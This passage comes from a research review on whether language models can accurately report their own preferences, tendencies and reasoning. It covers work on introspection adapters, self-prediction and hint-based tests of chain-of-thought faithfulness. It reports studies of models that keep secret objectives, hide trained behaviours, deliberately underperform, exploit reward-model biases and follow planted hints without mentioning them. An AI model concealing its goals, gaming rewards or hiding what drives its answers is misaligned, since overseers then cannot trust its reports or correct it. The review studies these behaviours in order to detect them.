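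The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to contradict their choices. Leftover common sense cannot easily explain this, because it should be unrelated to random preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation.

The delay was clearest in a 32B model that they tuned further:

| Training steps | Choices match intended preferences | Reports match choices |
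|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, the model's choices improved only a little, but its reports of its preferences went from nearly useless to about as accurate as those of people in Morris's study. None of the training examples asked for a report. At 32 examples per step, the model had seen about 320 choices for each character after 1,000 steps and about 960 after 3,000. Someone who tested it only at 1,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that it couldn't describe its preferences.

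Atkinson and colleagues chose this training run from 15 with randomly varied settings, partly because its reports were accurate after 2,000 steps. The run therefore shows that accurate reports can emerge without training on reports, but not how often they do.

The gap also depended on whether the model could reason before answering. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, its reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training, and the early collapse did not appear. This result comes from only one run. One possible explanation is that the model works through some imagined choices as it writes and infers its preferences from them. Its report would then be accurate, but it would not meet Lindsey's condition that the influence must not pass through the model's outputs.

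### Where the model stores a preference

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues compared the layers of a model that could not report its preferences at 1,000 training steps but could at 3,000. They switched off the adapter one layer at a time, starting from the first of the 64 layers and then, separately, from the last, and recorded when the model's choices and reports stopped matching the intended preferences. At 3,000 steps, this happened five or six layers earlier in the stack. Training had apparently moved the information about preferences towards the beginning of the network.

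They suggest that this made accurate reports possible. To choose a washing machine, the model only has to produce one letter, so information about Samsa's taste for noise can enter at a late layer and still affect the choice. To report the preference, the model has to turn it into a number attached to the word "noise". Qwen3 already had some mechanisms for putting information into words before this training, but they cannot use a preference that enters at a layer after they have run.

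Comparing two stages of one model cannot show that the location of the information caused the change, because much else may have changed. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tried to control the location directly by training adapters on only the early layers of the 14B model and freezing the rest. This model has 40 layers and had failed to report its preferences when they trained all of them. When they trained the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still chose well, with correlations of at least 0.75, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

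These adapters also had fewer weights, which could have explained the improvement. A control experiment instead trained only the later layers, and the correlation between the reports and the choices was then about zero or negative. So the number of trained weights does not explain the improvement, and the experiment is good evidence that their location matters.

Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in a different task. They trained Gemma on the inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as 3*x* + 2, and then asked it to describe the function. The model could describe almost nothing about the function when the adapter covered all the layers, but it did well when the adapter covered a single early layer. They thought the smaller adapter did better because it was less likely to overfit, meaning to learn the training examples too narrowly. Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest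 that the layer's position may have mattered too.

### Comparing how a model chooses and how it reports

A report can match behaviour by luck, so Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that choices and reports have a common cause. Their test works as follows:

1. They take the 32B model at 1,000 steps and at 3,000 steps, and freeze both.
2. On top of each, they train a small adapter on the choices of one new character, using the same data for both. The adapter on the later model gives accurate reports and the adapter on the earlier model does not, although both choose well.
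3. They turn each adapter up gradually from off to fully on, and estimate how much each of its parts contributes to the choices. They do the same for the reports.
4. They compare the two sets of contributions. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the two patterns are unrelated.

Across 32 pairs of adapters, the average similarity was 0.34 for adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. In the accurate adapters, the 38th layer mattered most for both choices and reports. In the inaccurate ones, the 38th layer mattered most for reports but the 49th mattered most for choices, as if the reports drew on a different layer from the one that stored the preference.

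To check these estimates, they activated only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their effect.

This method would be valuable for claims that nobody can check, because it does not require anyone to read the report or know whether it is true. But it does not yet work for individual models, because the accurate adapters' scores varied so much that they overlapped with those of the other adapters. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high similarity as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low similarity as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. An accurate adapter with a low score might be giving a correct report for the wrong reasons.

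The comparison also has a confound. All the accurate adapters were applied to the model with 3,000 steps of training, and all the inaccurate ones to the model with 1,000, so the similarity might reflect the longer training rather than the accuracy of the reports. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a hundred characters within the 1,000-step model, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. The correlation between accuracy and similarity, which they call "a sign of life", was positive but only 0.20, and the range of plausible values went down almost to zero.

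### Does the delay occur in other models?

Atkinson and colleagues repeated part of the work on two Gemma 4 models, the small E4B and a larger one with 31 billion weights, using 15 combinations of training settings. Only runs of the larger model had both good choices (a correlation of at least 0.9) and accurate reports (at least 0.8). In all the other runs with good choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower.

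The delay did not appear in the Gemma runs. Within a run, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. Accurate reports therefore do not always emerge late in language models, and the delay may depend on the model or the training settings. The finding about location held up better, because the Gemma model with accurate reports also stored its preferences in earlier layers.

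In both families, larger models do better, and good choices do not guarantee good reports. The evidence comes only from models trained with adapters, not fully retrained ones, and from preferences that are simple weighted sums of five attributes. Atkinson and colleagues explain why a model that stores a preference in earlier layers could report it, but they do not know why training moves the information there when the examples reward only correct choices.

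A model whose reports stay poor may still have the information, but in the wrong place for reporting it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* describes adapters trained to elicit a model's reports of what it learned in training.

---

I did not use the Betley et al. page (S10) because the researcher's tool had blocked that paper as "not to be used", and it is still unclear whether the ban covers this copy. The section's account of Betley et al. comes from the other pages, so it lacks the paper's own numbers, controls and results on naming triggers. I can add them if you clear the source.

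## When a model misdescribes itself, is the knowledge missing or only unsaid?

A model that describes itself wrongly may lack the relevant information, or it may have the information and fail to use it in its answer. The wrong answer looks the same either way. Similarly, a person who often interrupts others but says they rarely do may not have noticed the habit, or may prefer not to admit it.

To test whether a model lacks knowledge about itself or only fails to state it, researchers have reworded their questions, given models more information and trained them to report on themselves. The knowledge is probably missing if none of these helps, and was probably already there if a small change produces accurate descriptions. Results from training are the hardest to interpret, because training can also teach a model something new.

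### Models that predict their own behaviour badly

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, presents the broadest evidence that the knowledge is missing. They ran six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models on nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in all.

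Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. The sycophancy test, for instance, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, across different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero, because its predictions do not show in which subjects it is more likely to give way.

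| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Showing models the exact questions improved their predictions, but asking them about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking them about themselves. Averaging the other models' predictions about *themselves* worked better still (+0.35). A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

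These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was peculiar to it:

> model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56, so more than half of the reliable variation is specific to that model. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge tests, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for tests of whether an agent breaks the policies it has to follow. So in many of the evaluations, the models had distinctive behavior to know about.

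Frontier models did not describe themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Where they did improve, they improved just as much at predicting AI systems in general.

Models did consistently rate themselves more favorably than a generic AI agent. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates 0.15 lower than the agent's when working from a description, and 0.09 lower when shown the exact questions. In the knowledge tests, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so they present it as descriptive.

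This flattering shift suggests that models leave some things unsaid. In PropensityBench, a test of misuse under pressure, most models denied that they would misbehave, and their predictions did not correlate with what they did. When the models had to choose which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave in, the correlation rose to 0.21. But it was 0.26 when they were asked about AI agents in general, so the knowledge they had held back was probably about AI systems in general.

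Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so that no single admission is visible. It did not help where direct questions had failed, though it should have if the models had known their rates and merely been reluctant to admit them.

The people in Morris and colleagues' study described their own preferences better than observers did, but Blandfort and Pawar's models had no such advantage. An outside model that read a record of a model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better (+0.28) than the model itself did after reading the same record (+0.19).

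### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became much better at predicting the tendency they had trained on, including in new categories of question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

However, the training also changed the behaviour, so the trained model differs slightly from the one the record describes. The tendency moved about five times as far in Llama as in Gemma 4 31B, whose predictions stayed close to its original record. Repeating the process could in principle produce a model that matches its own record, but one round does not guarantee it.

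The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on 30,000 questions about how it would answer particular prompts. Its accuracy on new categories of behaviour rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. But its descriptions of its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

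One possible explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its internal state comes to contain information about the answer it is about to give, and training can connect that information to a report. A rate across hundreds of prompts is not present in any single computation, only in the model's policy across all of those prompts. Similarly, a person who says "um" in a tenth of their sentences can't find that proportion in any one sentence, so they would have to count or have someone tell them. On this view, training a model on a record of its behaviour is like telling the person the figure. The model memorises the figure for the kind of question it has seen and does not apply it to other kinds.

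Blandfort and Pawar offer this as a hypothesis, and it probably does not apply to every general tendency. Models fine-tuned to take risks can often describe themselves as risk-seeking, although risk-seeking also shows up only across many choices. Their fine-tuning may act as a nearly constant push that leaves some trace even when the model answers a question about itself, whereas a rate that results from many unrelated computations would leave no such trace. If so, whether a model can report a tendency depends less on how many situations the tendency covers than on whether it has a single common cause.

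### The test of privileged access

The training on particular prompts followed a method from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Models were asked about their hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

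Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first, so that both had the same evidence. If the first model did better, it must have used something other than that evidence.

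| Model whose behaviour is the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability alone cannot explain the difference. More data did not close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, with no meaningful gain after 10,000 examples.

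A further experiment is harder to explain by training data. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for its old behaviour.

They also tested whether models can predict how likely each of their answers is. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model asked to predict that letter would answer "a" with 70% probability. Training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. On this kind of test, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own answers, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3.

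Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property in question. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody could recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. Simulation would also explain why models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because a long text is too much to simulate before answering. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way to a user. Llama predicted this about itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it for Llama 76.5% of the time.

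### Self-knowledge or similarity?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that similarity alone may explain why a model predicts its own behaviour well. Llama may learn to predict Llama's behaviour more easily than GPT-4o does because the two models have different training data and tendencies. A fairer test would compare a model with one nearly identical to it.

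Song and colleagues used 21 models with openly available weights, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a grammatical sentence *S*₁ and an ungrammatical one, *S*₂:

> Δdirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

If the model gives the correct sentence eight times the probability of the incorrect one, Δdirect is about 2.1. The other measure compares the probabilities of the possible answers when the model is asked, for instance, which sentence is better English. If models can introspect, a model's answers to such questions should follow its own Δdirect more closely than its twin's.

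Song and colleagues found that a model's answers to questions about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. Only the probabilities of unrelated models matched significantly worse. A second experiment on choosing the next word, which included nonsense sentences with no correct answer, gave the same result. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures of grammatical knowledge never exceeded 0.25, although the models did well on both. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge models use to answer questions about grammar is dissociated from the knowledge they use to produce sentences.

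Song and colleagues' result does not directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song's models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. Song's objection still weakens the claim that the trained models had *privileged* access, since Binder and colleagues never trained a near twin for comparison. But a model can know something about itself even if another model could know it too. If its twin makes the same predictions, both may contain the relevant information, just as a person knows their own height even though anyone with a tape measure could find it out.

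Lindsey thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this does not show explicit awareness of how they process information.

### Training models to predict themselves

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) supports the view that models can learn to predict themselves without privileged access. It tested models on nine types of question about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the answer. In one case, a misleading sentence in a mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, but the model predicted that it would make no difference.

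Zeng and colleagues measured how much better each model did than a rule based only on how often the model behaved in a certain way. This matters because a model whose answer changes in 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always saying its answer won't change. Reinforcement learning improved the overall score in all three model families they tested.

They then checked whether a model predicted itself better than another trained model did. Qwen could outperform Llama at predicting Llama, but when they paired Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both learned to predict their own behaviour much better, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it just as well. All these models were much smaller than those in which Binder and colleagues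 found a large effect. That effect almost vanished in the weaker GPT-3.5, so negative results from small models don't rule out an advantage in larger ones.

The main evidence on the other side comes from models' explanations of their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helped a second model predict the first one's behaviour, then replaced the explanation with one from a third model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful in every family tested. Some of this advantage could come from models having access to reasoning they had written out, but it also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not write out reasoning first. However, Song's objection applies here too, because the replacement explanations always came from a different family, never from a near twin.

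The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. It also mentions a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than at predicting other models'.

### Information that models have but do not report

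Sometimes researchers know that a model has the information because they put it there. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 a second objective in its instructions and told it to keep the objective secret. When they questioned the model, it denied having a second objective. They then trained it on 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer was correct. None of the examples involved secret objectives, but the trained model admitted to having one almost every time and rarely claimed to have one when it did not. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

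The training could not have taught the model its objective, so it must have changed the model's willingness to disclose it. But the model could read that objective in its context. A tendency that exists only in the weights may be much harder to report, even for a willing model.

Researchers can also look for unreported information inside a model with a linear probe, a simple statistical rule fitted to examples to predict something from the model's internal state. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Ferrara's finding that probes could detect artificial changes to a model's internal state even when the model's reports about them were unreliable. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model could use it, because a probe may pick up a pattern that doesn't affect anything the model does. Similarly, a very sensitive test of human learning may detect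 knowledge that the person does not consciously have.

### How an introspection adapter works

A more direct approach is to train models to describe what earlier training taught them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this in four steps, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of the same model, each to have a known behaviour. One always chose the cheapest home, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to correct spelling.
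2. They wrote a first-person description of each behaviour and paired it with general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts.
3. They trained one additional adapter on all the copies together, so that each copy would answer these questions with its own description.
4. They had the adapter describe other copies that it had not trained on, scored its answers for accuracy, and trained it to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

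The third step minimises this quantity:

> loss(*A*) = − average of log *p*(description | question), using the model *M* + *Δᵢ* + *A*

*M* is the original model, *Δᵢ* is the small set of weights that gave copy *i* its behaviour, and *A* is the introspection adapter. Training changes only *A*. The questions are general, and *A* is the same for every copy, so only *Δᵢ* can make one copy's answer differ from another's. To do well, the adapter therefore has to use the effect of *Δᵢ* on the model. Shenoy and colleagues also removed obvious clues from the fine-tuning data, for example by rewriting responses that stated the rule they followed.

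They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting a country's interests. Its developers had trained these models not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. This is a lenient measure, because one correct description among many wrong ones was enough. In a more demanding test, an AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the best alternative tool.

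Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores outputs during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it did so. It had 52 known behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers stated the aim that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. The adapter had learned to state one behaviour per model, so it may not have learned to identify a common purpose. Alternatively, the model may not represent the aim in a form that the adapter could use.

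The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, which had none of the trained behaviours, its output often described behaviours from its training examples. They also tested it on two models that deliberately underperform on certain tasks. Its output described this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that do not underperform. The difference is useful for comparing many models, but a single report is weak evidence.

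### An adapter for one model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Taras Kutsyk and Bartosz Zieliński found that the introspection adapter was unpredictable. It always identified a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but never one that switched to French entirely. For the second model, nearly all the adapter's answers confidently named a wrong behaviour.

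The method trains a separate adapter for each model, using the data that taught the model its behaviour. It first records the model's internal state as it reads these examples and ordinary prompts, and calculates the average difference between the two, called the behaviour direction. The adapter then learns to keep the internal state close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the answers in ordinary English, because a model that had learned to reply in French might otherwise reply in French rather than say that it does.

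They tested both kinds of adapter on seven hidden behaviours and one model without any. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The task-specific adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, and the general one on 39%. Of all answers, 29% from the task-specific adapters and 59% from the general one described a wrong behaviour.

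Correct answers often included an invented trigger. A model might correctly say that it switches to French but claim that it does so after a Spanish greeting, when the real trigger was an unusual marker in the prompt. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not score whether the reported conditions were right, so the success rates measure only whether models described the behaviour correctly.

The reports depended on what the model had learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński took five versions of the French-switching model from different stages of its training and made an adapter for each. Before the model reliably responded to the trigger, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Afterwards, more than half did. The training data was the same throughout, so the adapters were not just summarising that data.

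Models could also describe behaviours that went beyond their training examples. One model trained to give false answers to trivia questions began to give false answers more widely. With its adapter, most of its self-reports described a general tendency to say untrue things. However, human raters checked a sample of the reports that an AI judge had classed as general and agreed with only about 30% of the classifications.

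### Does an adapter reveal knowledge or supply a way to read it?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter mainly brings out an ability the model already has. Their best evidence is that much smaller changes also work. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state made correct reports 2.4 times as common as with no change.

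The fixed vector is the same for hundreds of different behaviours, so the specific content of each correct report must come from the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that the model has the information, but how readily it can report it is less clear. In the same paper's other tests, Qwen models without an adapter described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. If the starting point was similar here, the model was still silent or wrong in more than three quarters of cases with the fixed vector.

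The model that Atkinson and colleagues studied could at first act on its preferences but not describe them, which suggests that a model can have information it is unable to report. Calling this knowledge "unsaid" would be misleading, since changing the question would not have brought it out unless the model could first work through some choices. An introspection adapter may help by making such information available to the mechanisms that put it into words. Results from single-layer adapters fit this idea, because the adapters worked best in the middle of the model and worse in later layers.

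The task-specific method gives the model more help. Kutsyk and Zieliński calculate the behaviour direction themselves and train the model to keep it active while it answers. The researchers also supply the relevant state in Lindsey's example of the model made to write "love". Relying on a supplied direction may also be why the triggers are so often wrong. If the direction mostly encodes what the model does and little about when, the model has to guess the trigger.

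Both kinds of adapter therefore seem to take information from the model and add a way of expressing it that the model largely lacked. The more an adapter has to add, the less its success shows about what the model could have reported on its own. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter produces introspection in Binder's sense, because they did not test whether a different model could learn to produce equally good descriptions from the same evidence.

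## Do reinforcement-learned policies and reasoning models say what they are doing?

Most models in self-report experiments learned their behaviour by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning can teach a model habits that no example showed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński) left testing self-reports of such habits as a next step, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Agarwal's recipe model comes closest, because reinforcement learning also taught it to avoid five ingredients. It could name almost none of them.

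Reasoning models learn through reinforcement to write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a self-report made during the task, the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon trusted more in people than reports given afterwards. The best-known wrong explanation from a language model came when the model was asked about a sum it had already done.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 plus 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, saying that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model had used a different method.

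The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers traced the paths in four steps, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains in detail:

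1. A single neuron in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so they trained 30 million artificial units, called features, to reproduce what the neurons do. Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.
2. They gave the model the sum and calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer.
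3. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning, which left a diagram of the computation.
4. They tested such diagrams by changing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

The best test of the last-digit path uses a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes this citation. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the original model uses the feature to work out last digits.

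The rest of the diagram is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The features only approximate the model and do not cover attention, which moves information between words. In tests on a toy network with known workings, similar features sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Carrying takes several steps, so this kind of error could hide it.

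Work on other models makes this less likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A point's height can show how large the number is, and its position around the turn can show where the number falls in a repeating cycle, such as that of last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around the helix, much as we add hours on a clock face. This differs from the two paths in Claude, but it does not involve carrying in columns either.

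Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its connections until its sums were correct, but the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, it gave a reason that would have sounded plausible from anyone.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't trace the cause of every answer a model gives, so they usually test written reasoning by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and to defend the choice without mentioning the pattern. Both models are now obsolete, and neither had been trained by reinforcement learning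 to reason, but researchers still use the design.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again, adding a hint that pointed to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), or a piece of code that appears to check the answers.
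3. If the model switched to the hinted option, they treated the hint as a probable cause.
4. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged using the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, it switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two options 10 times. If random switches are spread evenly, about five of the 30 would have happened without the hint, which leaves about 25 that the hint caused. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 cases, the model's score is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

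When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it does include. For example, the hint might have decided between two options that the model did consider. Lindsey and colleagues give a clearer case of reasoning that misrepresents a computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced three pieces of written mathematics.

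| Problem | What the model wrote | What the tracing suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | It found the square root of 64 | It did find the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator, which it did not have | It guessed |
| The same cosine, as a step towards an answer that the user said was 4 | It calculated a cosine and then multiplied it by 5 | It divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine |

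In the last case, the written steps went from the cosine to the answer, but the model computed the cosine from the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. A wrong suggestion did not change the final result for the square root, although the model sometimes second-guessed itself.

### Policies that exploit a reward

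Chen and colleagues also tested how reinforcement learning affects written reasoning. When they rewarded a model for correct answers to hard problems, its reasoning at first acknowledged hints more often. That rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

In a further experiment, each training environment included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the training program rewarded that answer. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This is the clearest evidence so far of a policy that a model learned by reinforcement and did not report. Training did not penalize the model for mentioning the hint, so the model had not learned to hide it.

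The measure covers only what the model wrote while answering. If asked about its habits in a new context, the model might have described them accurately, as models fine-tuned to take risks did for Betley and colleagues. Models trained by reinforcement on rewards of this kind would be good subjects for the test that Kutsyk and Zieliński left for later.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that, like the reward-exploiting model on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter, had learned to cater to a reward model's known biases. Its silence about them is easier to explain, because its training, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, had penalized it for mentioning them. One supposed bias favored poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model added such verses about 85% of the time, although training had never directly rewarded it for doing so.

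A feature inside the model that represented these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one case when they presented the same sentences without conversation formatting. Turning down the bias features reduced the model's chance of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model therefore had internal information that connected its odd behaviours, and this information affected what it wrote.

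One behaviour depended much less on the bias features. Training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Cooking features, such as herbs, contributed most to this answer, although turning down the bias features still changed it to "vegetables". The researchers conclude that the model had learned both a general strategy of pleasing the reward model and a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate. If they are right, reinforcement learning can produce two policies that look alike from the outside, only one of which depends on information the model might be able to report.

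### Hints and reasoning in newer models

A 2026 replication found that all thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, followed planted hints, though less often when the hinted answer was wrong. It also found that Anthropic was mistaken when it said in several reports that its 2025 models rarely used such hints, which would make the test uninformative.

All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. This may be partly because a model given a correct hint can find good reasons for the answer and does not need to mention the hint. The gap also arises partly because models sometimes fix their own mistakes when asked again, which the correction for chance does not account for. When the replication left out questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the typical gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19.

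Newer models were not always more open about using hints. Models with publicly available weights acknowledged hints most often. The GPT-5.6 models, unlike the earlier GPT-5, frequently followed wrong hints but rarely acknowledged them. However, OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may omit some acknowledgements.

The percentages also depend heavily on which model judges the reasoning. R1's reasoning seemed far more faithful in the replication than in Chen's study. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six types of hint and 498 questions, got results close to the replication's. The judge seems to explain part of the disagreement. When two models judged the same texts by R1, Claude 3 Opus found acknowledgements much less often than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. Chen's figure of 39% for R1 is therefore unreliable, but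 the broader finding that models often use hints without mentioning them has held up.

Another way to test written reasoning is to check whether the answer depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts a step as necessary if removing it changes the answer, and as sufficient if that step alone produces the answer. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary, and at most 2% were sufficient. Fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative.

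It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's R1 also scored well. This is doubtful, because Grok 4's reasoning mode did poorly, and its developer, xAI, says it also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning. The tasks matter too. The comparison of 16 models used sentiment classification and school mathematics problems, which a strong model may be able to solve without writing out any steps. Even o4-mini's share of necessary steps fell to 24% on medical questions.

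A model might need every reasoning step it writes and still be influenced by a hint it never mentions. Reinforcement learning may therefore make written reasoning more useful to the model without making it a complete explanation of the model's answer.

### A chess engine and a language model

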